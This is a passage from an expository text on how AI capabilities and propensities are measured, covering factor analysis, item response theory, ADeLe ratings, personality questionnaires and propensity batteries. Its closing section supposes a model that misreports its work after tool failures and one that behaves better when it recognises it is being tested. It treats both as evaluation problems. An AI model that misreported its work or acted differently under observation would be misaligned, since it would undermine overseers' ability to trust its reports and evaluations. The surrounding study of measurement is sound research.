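Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compared compensatory and weakest-link rules. In their account, careful planning might make up for a poor memory for things one has to do later, but excellent spatial reasoning won't let someone drive if they haven't learned how.

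Researchers first asked which rule for combining abilities makes a system's abilities easier to work out from its answers. They rated about 19,500 benchmark questions on how much each demanded of eight groups of abilities, then simulated 20 systems with known abilities. Under a compensatory rule, a simulated system's chance of answering correctly depended on the average gap between its abilities and the question's demands. Under rules closer to a weakest-link rule, it depended more on the ability that fell furthest short of those demands.

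With the compensatory rule, the correlation between estimated and true abilities was 0.79 on average and 0.61 for the ability that was recovered worst. An intermediate rule raised these to 0.84 and 0.76. The rule nearest to the weakest link gave 0.85 and 0.72, so Prunty and colleagues chose the intermediate one. But they always used the same rule to simulate the answers and to analyse them. As they say, the comparison therefore shows which rule makes abilities easier to recover if it is true, but does not show how abilities combine in real tasks.

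They then matched six real models to 18 kinds of work activity, such as solving problems and building rapport. They weighted the abilities using 410 employees' judgments of which ones each activity needs, and combined them with the same family of means as Fourati. On average, nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise comparisons between models stayed the same as p varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model, ranked first for 17 of the 18 activities under every setting. In the remaining activity, administrative work, it lost first place only under the most extreme compensatory rule.

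The rule probably made so little difference because the six models had similar strengths and weaknesses, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest abilities overall, with a large lead in planning. We should expect the choice of rule to matter more when comparing a model with a person, whose strengths and weaknesses may be quite different. An employer also can't use the scores to judge whether a model is good enough for a job. The scores use the importance of each ability to the job, not the level the job requires, so a model can rank first for a job it can't do.

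### Rankings that change with the list

People often care less about a system's total score than about how it ranks against others, and that ranking can depend on which tests the average includes.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Memory | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70.0 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 80 | 73.3 |

Model B has the higher average over the three tests. If the evaluator drops the memory test, A leads by 85 to 70. If she keeps it but adds another mathematics test on which A again scores 90 and B 70, A leads by 75 to 72.5. She has learned nothing new about either model, but mathematics now counts twice. B's total on the original three tests is only 10 points higher than A's, so adding any test on which A beats B by more than 10 points will put A ahead.

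A weakest-link rule ranks systems by their lowest score, so adding a duplicate test can't change the ranking, because repeating a score never changes the minimum. A new kind of test can still reverse it. If B's lowest score is 70 and A's is 40, B ranks higher until someone adds a test on which B scores 30 and A scores 60. B's lowest score is then 30 and A's is still 40, so A ranks higher.

Some indexes rescale the results of each test so that the best system gets 100. Adding a system can then reverse the ranking of two others, even when the tests and those systems' original scores stay the same. Suppose A scores 60 and B 50 on one test, and A scores 20 and B 28 on another. After rescaling, B averages 91.7 and A 85.7. If a third system is added that scores 30 on the first test and 80 on the second, A's rescaled score on the second test drops from 71.4 to 25 and B's from 100 to 35. This shrinks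 B's lead on that test, and A now averages 62.5 to B's 59.2.

An evaluator can leave out each test in turn, or try several reasonable sets of weights, and report whether the ranking of systems changes. She doesn't need to do this when one system does at least as well as another on every test. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, though the weights affect how large the improvement looks.

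## Estimating a hidden ability from many tests

An evaluator who averages scores has to choose the weights. Psychologists often estimate the weights from the data instead. They treat the scores as effects of a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly, and use the pattern of scores to estimate how much of it each person or system has.

### A general factor

Charles Spearman introduced the first method of this kind, *factor analysis*, in 1904, after noticing that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Suppose many students take four tests, and their scores correlate as follows.

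| | Analogies | Arithmetic | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | | |
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| Digit memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Spearman's explanation was that every score depends partly on one general factor, which he called g, and partly on something peculiar to the test:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + eᵢ.

Here λᵢ is the test's *loading*, which is how strongly its scores depend on g, and eᵢ is the peculiar part. If the peculiar parts have nothing to do with g or with one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For analogies, this gives

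λ² = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81,

so the loading is 0.9. The same arithmetic gives 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for vocabulary and 0.6 for digit memory. These four numbers reproduce all six correlations, which didn't have to happen. If vocabulary and digit memory had correlated at 0.80, no four loadings would have fitted the table exactly, and the analyst might have added a second factor.

The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. In this example it is 81% for analogies and 36% for digit memory, and it averages 57.5% over the four tests. Among students with the same g, the scores would be uncorrelated. This is much like conditional independence in the earlier calculations, except that g is a quantity rather than a property that a system either has or lacks.

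*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the general version as x = Lf + e, where x is a list of test scores, f a shorter list of factors, L a table of loadings and e the errors. An *exploratory* analysis leaves all the loadings free. A *confirmatory* analysis sets some loadings to zero beforehand, where a theory implies that a test doesn't depend on a factor. In an exploratory analysis with two or more factors, many tables of loadings fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to choose one.

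### The same table without a general cause

It is tempting to conclude that students have one thing in their heads, g, that helps them on every test. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations don't establish this. Imagine that the mind has 100 small, independent elements, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Analogies use 81 elements, arithmetic 64, vocabulary 49 and digit memory 36. On average, analogies and arithmetic then share 100 × 0.81 × 0.64, or about 52 elements. If all the elements matter equally, their expected correlation is

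51.84 / √(81 × 64) = 0.72,

which is the figure in the table. The other five correlations also come out right. The loadings are the same as before, but now they reflect how many elements each test uses, and no single element affects every test by more than a little.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, the *mutualism model*, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. For example, a child with a good vocabulary gets more out of mathematics lessons. In the simplest case there are two abilities, x₁ and x₂, with unrelated natural limits K₁ and K₂. Growth stops when

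x₁ = K₁ + c × x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c × x₁,

where c is how much each helps the other. If the limits vary equally from child to child, the correlation between the two abilities is 2c / (1 + c²). With c = 0.3 this is 0.55, although nothing common to both abilities caused it.

An experiment could help to separate these explanations, which a table of correlations from a single occasion can't do. If teachers improve only a child's vocabulary, Spearman's account predicts no change in arithmetic, whereas the mutualism model predicts some improvement. Thomson's account predicts improvement if the lessons strengthened elements that both tests use. Such a table also can't show whether language models do well on many tests because of one general ability, because of thousands of separate regularities learned from text, or because a larger model is better at nearly everything.

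### Factors in language models

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The models came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models that stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Scores on any two tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. In an exploratory analysis with five factors, 15 of the 19 tasks loaded most heavily on the largest factor, which accounted for 72% of the *communal variance*. This is the variation that the five factors explain together. It excludes variation specific to each task, so the largest factor accounts for less than 72% of all the variation in scores.

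Two older studies that Kearns summarises also found that scores on nearly all tests correlate. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in 29 models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores across 591 models. They had first tried to group the tests by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The benchmarks may have caused the poor fit, but it is still a reason not to assume that abilities divide up in language models as they do in people.

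A sample of 4,395 models also contains less information than the same number of unrelated models would. The leaderboard's models had only 64 architectures, and many open models are slightly altered copies of others. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models and cut their sample from 3,862 to 591, whereas Kearns dropped only models with missing results.

Kearns thinks the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for a model's size, meaning its number of parameters. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the factor, even though the analysis used only test scores. Kearns therefore built a *structured capabilities model*. Unlike ordinary factor analysis, it assumes that size affects the hidden capabilities, which in turn affect the scores, and that each score rises with capability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It keeps the error terms, so scores can still reflect quirks of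 a task that are unrelated to capability.

With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the communal variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory. But when Kearns changed only the curve, the three largest factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of curve, rather than the information about size, seems to have broken up the general factor. The factors in these analyses may also correlate with one another, and something general could cause those correlations.

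Adding size improved two standard indices that balance fit against complexity, though it made the other measures of fit slightly worse. A factor can correlate with size and still be real. Strength, for example, correlates with muscle size but is not merely a proxy for it. When Kearns subtracted from each score what size alone would predict, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that are good at one task tend to be good at others even after allowing for size.

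### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Factor analysis usually starts from whole test scores. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, starts from answers to single questions. In its simplest form, due to Georg Rasch, each test-taker has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

p = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)).

The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability (θ) and difficulty (b). It is 73% when θ is 1 above b, 50% when they are equal, and 27% when θ is 1 below b. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a test-taker gets it right half the time.

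Suppose a language model answers three items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1. It gets the first two right and the third wrong. For any value of θ, we can multiply the probabilities of these three results to see how likely this pattern would be.

| Ability θ | Probability of right, right, wrong |
|---|---|
| −1 | 12% |
| 0 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 2 | 23% |

The estimate of θ is about 0.8, the value at which the pattern is most likely. With three items, the estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 1.3. With 100 items at each difficulty and two-thirds of all the answers right, the estimate would still be 0.8, but the standard error would be 0.13.

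If the model had instead answered two of three items correctly, and their difficulties were 1, 2 and 3, the estimate of its ability, θ, would be 2.8. Its percentage score would be the same in both cases. Unlike a percentage score, θ shouldn't rise when easy items are added to the test.

On a fixed set of items, the estimate depends only on how many answers are right. A model that failed the easiest of the first three items and passed the other two would also get an estimate of 0.8, even though that pattern is about seven times less likely. If many models solve hard items and fail easy ones, a single ability doesn't describe them well. A model that gets every item right has no finite estimate, because a higher θ always makes a perfect score more likely.

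More elaborate versions let items differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak test-takers, or account for guessing. If an item has four answer options, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty might solve it half the time and guess correctly in a quarter of the remaining cases, for a success rate of 62.5%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each language model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

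expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test. Suppose α is 1 on two benchmarks. Model A scores 27% and model B 73% on the first, so B is 2 units above A. On the second, B scores 27% and model C 50%, so C is 1 unit above B. C is therefore 3 units above A and should score about 88% on the first benchmark, which it has never taken. This inference works only if one kind of capability explains both sets of scores. If the first benchmark tests mathematics and the second tests recall of obscure facts, the 88% estimate may be badly wrong.

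Epoch chose its units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. The scale has no natural zero, so 167 against 150 doesn't mean Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5. The 17-point gap is a prediction that Astra will score higher on benchmarks, by an amount that depends on the benchmark. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per point, a model 17 points ahead of another would score 85% if the other scored 50%, 22% if it scored 5%, and 99% if it scored 95%.

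A gain of 17 points may not be the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes a theory in which measurement assigns numbers that preserve a relation between things, such as "is at least as capable as". Many sets of numbers preserve the same order, and test results don't determine which set to use. For instance, if we replace every ability θ in Rasch's formula with e^θ and every difficulty b with e^b, the formula in the new values is p = θ / (θ + b), and it makes exactly the same predictions. But abilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second step is now larger than the first. Whether progress in index points has sped up or slowed down therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

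### Difficulty defined by failure

Voudouris and colleagues object to item response theory as most AI researchers use it. A high difficulty parameter, b, shows that many systems failed an item, but not what made it hard. Two items can have the same b for different reasons, and researchers can't write a new item with a chosen difficulty without knowing what makes items difficult. The estimates also shift when researchers add stronger systems or remove weaker ones, although a system's capability can't depend on which others they test. Since estimating b requires observed answers that people can check, researchers can't use the method for tasks that are beyond human ability or too dangerous to run.

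Some of this objection is less damaging than it looks. An estimate can depend on other systems even though the capability doesn't, just as a surveyor's estimate of a hill's height depends on the landmarks she used to calibrate her instruments. Rasch's formula also implies that the choice of systems matters little. Suppose two items have difficulties 0 and 1. A system with θ = 1 passes them 73% and 50% of the time, and one with θ = −1 passes them 27% and 12% of the time. The gap between the items is 1 in log-odds for both systems, so weak and strong systems should yield the same estimate of how much harder the second item is. Evaluators can check this. If the gap differs between groups of systems, the formula doesn't hold for them and the objection stands. This may well be common among language models, because their training differs so much.

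Evaluators can also fix the item difficulties once and reuse them for new systems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does this, then tests whether a model's work on easy items predicts its ability on hard ones. The researchers took items that the three best older models had all solved, and kept only the new models' correct solutions. A language model compared solutions in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict each new model's θ on the harder items. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as able as the average older one. That baseline is easy to beat when models keep improving. The method sometimes failed in earlier periods, particularly by underestimating the first reasoning models in early 2025, which solved problems in a way that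 the older reference models didn't.

The best reply to the objection about extrapolation is one that Voudouris and colleagues accept. They don't object to item response theory when a theory explains the difficulties. In tests of working memory, for example, people have to remember some items while dealing with distracting ones, and theory predicts that the task gets harder when the distractors are the same items in a different order. The *linear logistic test model* builds such predictions into the formula by calculating b from features of the item. An invented version for arithmetic might be

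b = 0.5 × steps + 0.2 × digits − 3.

A problem with five-digit numbers then has difficulty 0 if it takes four steps and difficulty 3 if it takes ten. A system with θ = 0 should solve the ten-step problem about 5% of the time, a prediction we can make before any system has tried it. The prediction could still be wrong, because the weights 0.5 and 0.2 come from shorter problems and might not hold for longer ones.

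### Rating the demands beforehand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach from arithmetic to almost anything a language model might be asked in text. Its method, ADeLe, rates each item on 18 scales before using any model's scores. Eleven of the scales cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+", and every level has a written description and three examples. A false-belief question might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

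The last two scales cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere. A model may have memorised the answer to a common item. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. A model that gets 90% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time, even though each addition is no harder. Zhou and colleagues also record how easily someone could guess the answer.

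The researchers used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on the scales, and tested 15 language models. Five people rated a sample of the items, and their agreed ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 on average. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* uses the same ratings in its work on propensities.

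To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues select items on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They plot a model's success rate at each level of that demand, fit an S-shaped curve, and define the ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and an accuracy of 62% on the 3,785 items. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 items at level 5 another 500 times would lower the accuracy below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

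The calculation uses no other model's results, so the objection about comparison groups does not apply. We can also use it to explain failures. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we can predict that the model will fail because its second ability is 2 and the item demands 4.

The ratings can also show what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks require abilities their designers never mentioned, or include too few levels of the ability they are supposed to measure.

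The weak point is the ratings. Agreement between people and GPT-4o shows that both understand the scales in the same way, but it doesn't show that the scales capture what makes items hard for a language model. Zhou and colleagues say there is no ground truth for the levels, and they treat success in prediction as a further test of the scales. The estimates also depend somewhat on the choice of items. Repeating an item doesn't change them, but replacing the level 5 items with others that also deserve a 5 might, if the new ones were hard in a way that none of the scales measures. Some demands are also difficult to separate, because items that are high on one are nearly always high on another. Abstraction, for instance, correlates above 0.8 with two other scales.

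ADeLe comes closer than the other methods to what Voudouris and colleagues recommend, perhaps because José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both papers.

### Predicting results on a new task

We can compare these methods by how well they predict test scores, without first agreeing on what ability is. Kearns removed each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated every language model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the removed task to work out how much that task depended on each capability, and predicted the top 20%.

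The main alternative was an *observational scaling law*, a method Ruan and colleagues published in 2024. It compresses each model's benchmark scores into a few numbers, then uses an S-shaped curve to predict new scores from them. Unlike factor analysis, it does not account for errors specific to each test, so a quirk of one test's format can affect the capability estimate. Kearns also tried predicting scores from model size alone.

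| Method | What it needs to predict a new result | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | Weaker models' scores on the new task | 3.561 (squared error) |
| Observational scaling law | The same, plus scores on other tasks | 1.473 (squared error) |
| Structured capabilities model | The same, plus model sizes | 1.156 (squared error) |
| ADeLe | Ratings of the new items, plus the model's own results on rated items | 0.022 (calibration error) |

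Estimating capabilities from other tasks clearly works better than using size alone. The structured model's advantage over the scaling law is much less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a fair coin flipped 19 times would land heads at least 12 times about 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference in average error isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from one task, working out when events happened, on which both methods did badly.

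The ADeLe figure is a calibration error, so it is on a different scale from the other three. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each language model, which uses an item's ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. The calibration error measures how far these probabilities are from the actual success rates. If a predictor gives many items a 70% chance and the model gets 60% of them right, the error for those items is 0.10. On unfamiliar tasks, the predictor's error was 0.022, compared with 0.075 for a fine-tuned Llama model that took the items themselves as input. The predictor was only slightly better than the Llama model at predicting which items the language model would get right. Its probabilities are therefore good enough to estimate how often a model will fail at a new kind of work, but less useful for choosing which answers to check.

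None of these studies tested factor analysis, item response theory and ADeLe on the same new tasks, so we don't know which predicts best overall. If dozens of other models have already attempted a task, their scores directly show how hard it is, and Kearns's method or item response theory can use them. When a company has a task that no model has tried, those methods have no scores to use, but someone can still rate the task's demands for ADeLe. ADeLe's predictor also learns from the company's own model, so it doesn't rely on that model being like earlier ones, an assumption that failed for the first reasoning models. However, it assumes that the ratings cover whatever makes the new task hard.

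## Inferring what a system tends to do

An estimate of a model's ability helps to predict whether it can finish a task, but not whether it will tell the truth about how it did so, which depends on its propensities. Psychologists argued for years about whether people have stable propensities, and much of that argument also applies to language models.

### Single acts and averages

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed the research on personality and found that people's behaviour in one situation poorly predicted their behaviour in another, with correlations rarely above 0.3 or 0.4. Someone who returns a lost wallet, for instance, might still cheat on her taxes. Mischel concluded that the idea of broad personality traits was untenable, except possibly for intelligence.

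Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that averages over many occasions are much more stable than single acts. A single act depends on mood, company and luck as well as character, and these other influences tend to cancel out in an average. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the size of the effect. If the results on any two items correlate at r across a group of people, the reliability of an average over k items is

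R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Reliability here means the correlation we expect between that average and an average over k other items of the same kind. With r = 0.2, five items give a reliability of 1/1.8, or 0.56, and twenty give 4/4.8, or 0.83. The formula works because we can split the variation in each result into a stable share, r, and a chance share, 1 − r. Averaging leaves the stable share unchanged and divides the chance share by k.

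A reliable average can still predict someone's next act poorly, because the chance variation in a single act is not averaged out. The correlation between the average and one further act is √(R × r), where R is the reliability of the average and r is the correlation between single acts.

| Items averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
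| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The last column can't exceed √0.2, or about 0.45, however many items we average. Mischel was therefore right that single acts are hard to predict, and Epstein was also right that averages are more predictable.

Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, compared the consistency of averages and single reports in everyday life. They gave 42 students watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. At each alarm, the students recorded how they felt and what they were doing, which produced 3,512 reports. Students' average rating of how productive they felt in the first three weeks correlated at 0.71 with their average for the next three. Diener and Larsen estimated a correlation of only 0.10 between two single reports.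 Satisfaction with life was the main exception, at 0.87 even for single reports.

Averaging helped less when the situation changed. Students' average productivity while working correlated at 0.19 with their average productivity during recreation, and for sociability the correlation was 0.01. (All these correlations are corrected for measurement error.) The data were reports of feelings rather than observations of behaviour, but they show that a tendency can be stable over time without carrying over from one kind of situation to another. An evaluator who averages a thousand test conversations may likewise get a stable figure that applies only to similar conversations.

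An average can be reliable without being valid. Suppose, with invented figures, that honesty accounts for 5% of the variation in each answer to an honesty questionnaire, and a separate wish to look good accounts for 15%. Any two answers then correlate at 0.2, so the average of twenty answers has a reliability of 0.83. But that average correlates at only 0.46 with honesty, compared with 0.79 with the wish to look good. Even with unlimited questions, the correlation with honesty would rise only to 0.50.

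The formula needs some care with language models. Like any correlation, r will be close to zero when the models in a group hardly differ, even if each one's behaviour is easy to predict. Running one prompt many times improves the estimate for that prompt but gives no information about other prompts.

### Asking a model about its personality

The easiest way to estimate a person's traits is a questionnaire, and researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether a model's answers predict its behaviour. They used one standard questionnaire for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another for self-regulation, which includes self-control.

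Han and colleagues then gave 12 models tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. To test sycophancy, they recorded whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing the dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. They treated this match as a measure of honesty, though a model that knows its own limits could still lie. They ran each item 27 times, with three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), three randomness settings and three repetitions.

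Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in earlier research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only one, Qwen3-235B, was clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. With 12 models tested, there is a fair probability that at least one would appear to do better than chance even if none really did.

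The 24% is higher than the roughly 5% we would expect from chance at the usual threshold, so the answers may have some connection with behaviour, though not the same one as in people. This makes the questionnaire hard to use, because someone who reads that a model is "agreeable" will expect the human pattern. The comparison with people is a little unfair, however, because human traits also predict single tasks weakly, so we shouldn't expect every link to appear in the right direction. A group of people who took the same tests would have been a better standard than directions from earlier studies.

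Han and colleagues found that post-training made the questionnaire answers less variable for five of the six traits, and the relations between traits more like those in people. A developer who looked only at questionnaires could conclude that a model had acquired a coherent character. The invented honesty questionnaire has the same weakness, since training a model to describe itself consistently would make its answers more reliable whether or not its behaviour changed.

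An experiment with personas gives stronger evidence, because the researchers changed something and observed the effect. They told models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and tested whether the questionnaire or the behaviour revealed which models had been instructed. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the agreeable persona by between 37 and 81. The same rise in sycophantic behaviour multiplied them by between 0.95 and 1.4. A persona with high self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had little effect on risk-taking in the card game.

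The results also depended on how the persona was worded. The agreeable persona went with lower self-regulation in some styles of prompt and higher self-regulation in others, so an evaluator who used only one style might have reported its result as a fact about the model. The self-regulation persona raised self-reported conscientiousness even more than it raised self-regulation.

By contrast, a 2023 study by Serapio-García and colleagues found that personalities created by prompting did carry over to other tasks, according to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. Both results can be right if a persona affects some behaviours and not others. For example, telling a model to be agreeable may make its writing friendlier without making it give way on a moral dilemma. Han and colleagues tested personas on only two behaviours and left out reasoning models, so their findings may not hold for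 current systems. The findings are still a good reason to observe the behaviour of interest instead of asking the model to describe it.

### Too little and too much

Inferring a tendency from behaviour requires a model of how the tendency affects behaviour. The formulas for ability in the previous section don't work here, because they assume that having more of the measured trait is always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of a system choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best if the goal is to maximise average winnings. A very cautious system takes the certain $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500.

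Suppose we place risk aversion on a scale where negative numbers mean seeking risk and positive numbers mean avoiding it. The researchers put the acceptable band for this item between −3 and 1. For a system with propensity θ and an item with lower limit l and upper limit u, the chance of success is

p = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′h)².

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, h is half the width of the band, and a′ sets how steeply the chance of success falls at the edges. The first factor is small when the propensity is too low, and the second when it is too high. Dividing by σ(a′h)² makes success certain in the middle of the band, provided nothing else causes failure. The steepness is a′ = a + e^(1/h) − 1, where a is the item's basic slope, so that narrow bands have steeper edges and the chance of success at each limit stays near 50%.

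With a = 1, the gambling item gives these results:

| Risk aversion θ | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 17% |

A wider band makes an item easier to answer correctly. Suppose a system that prefers red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will make it choose wrongly. When an item has no upper limit, the second factor disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

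An evaluator can find the θ that makes a system's successes and failures most likely, as in Rasch's model. The researchers did this for 12 models and four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to give opinions on things one knows nothing about. They wrote about 250 three-option questions for each propensity and kept them easy, so that a wrong answer would reflect a bias rather than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, rated the band for each question.

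The researchers then gave each model system prompts that told it to have the propensity to a specified degree, from −3 to +3. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the instructed and measured levels correlated at 0.9 or higher. Most of the exceptions concerned introversion, where one model's correlation was only 0.12. Without such a prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, so it was strongly inclined to take risks on these questions.

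This result and Han and colleagues' seem opposed because the two experiments tested different things. When a model is told to seek risk and then given a question with one plainly risky option, it only has to follow the instruction. Han and colleagues looked for effects on behaviour not mentioned in the persona. High correlations in the first kind of experiment show that the scale responds when a propensity changes in an obvious way, but not that a model's unprompted score will predict what it does in a less obvious setting.

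### Does the propensity improve predictions?

A tougher test is whether propensities improve predictions that already account for ability. The researchers collected 360 questions, each paired with a passage, and half of the questions couldn't be answered from their passages. A model that overreaches will invent answers to those, and one that is too cautious will decline to answer the others. For each model, the researchers trained predictors of whether it would get a question right. One version used only the question's 18 ADeLe demand ratings, and another also used its rating for ultracrepidarianism.

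The predictor was scored by AUROC, which is how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. When models were told to be neither rash nor timid, the average AUROC rose from 0.673 to 0.689 with the additional rating.

The researchers also tried six existing benchmarks that were not designed to measure propensities, including law-school and civil-service exams. When the predictor was trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, adding three propensity ratings raised AUROC by only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. When it was tested on a benchmark left out of its training data, the gain was 0.019, with improvements for 10 of 12 models (p = 0.0068).

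A gain of 0.019 means the predictor correctly orders about two more pairs in every hundred. The gain is small, but it comes on unfamiliar tasks, where evaluators most need help. The 12 models also belong to only four families, so they provide less independent evidence than the p-value assumes. Exam questions may be poorly suited to showing a large effect, because they leave little room for a model to be greedy or reckless. The researchers expect propensities to matter more when systems work on long tasks or deal with people, but they haven't tested this.

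### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026, an overlapping group of researchers published *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which extends the approach to 28 propensities and 8,376 items. The propensities include risk aversion, the need for power, altruism, narcissism and the value a system places on tradition. GPT-4o wrote the items from the researchers' prompts, mostly as high-stakes scenarios. Each item has a stated goal and three options: one that serves the goal, one that expresses the bias, and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. In one of the researchers' model examples for cooperativeness, an AI anaesthesiologist must choose whether to send a surgeon the patient's heart-rate data or to keep its independence and let the patient die.

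Each item tests for bias in only one direction, because its band starts or ends at an extreme of the scale, as in −3 to +1 or −1 to +3. An evaluator therefore needs items of both kinds to locate a system that could err either way.

The researchers checked the items by having a second model, GPT-5.1, rate each item's band without seeing the one GPT-4o had intended. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the items and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. These figures are weak evidence that GPT-5.1 can tell a mild bias from a strong one. The items were split equally among six intended bands: −3 to 0, −3 to +1, −3 to +2, −2 to +3, −1 to +3 and 0 to +3. A rater who identified only the direction of the bias, and always chose the middle band for that direction, would match exactly on 33% of items and come within one level on all of them.

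The researchers say that they tested only whether the materials are consistent, that no ground truth exists for the bands, and that they haven't yet estimated any system's propensities. Two of the battery's scales, the need for power and the value placed on power, come from separate lines of research on people, and nobody knows whether they are separate in machines. Many items also describe a situation and ask for a choice, so, as with questionnaires, a model that chooses the cooperative option on paper may behave differently when it has tools and a task to finish.

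### Behaviour too rare for a test to catch

An average tendency matters less when a single occurrence can do great harm. If a model deceives no one in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of deception, p, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no deception is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% when p exceeds about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the approximate 95% upper bound on the rate. For n trials without deception, the bound is roughly 3/n.

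A rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 cases of deception in a million uses. The evaluator would need around three million trials with no deception to lower the bound to one in a million. The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower, but the 1,000 trials can't establish that.

The calculation makes assumptions that often fail. If the 1,000 trials consist of 50 scenarios with 20 runs each, and runs of the same scenario tend to go the same way, the evaluator has closer to 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 5.8%. If an automated grader notices only half the cases of deception, the bound on the true rate roughly doubles, even when the trials are independent.

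Above all, the trials have to resemble use. Suppose a model misreports its work only when a tool has failed and it can't finish the task. If this situation arises in one of every 500 uses, and the model misreports in half of those cases, it will make 1,000 false reports in a million uses. A test in which the tools always work would find none of them, however many trials it included. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

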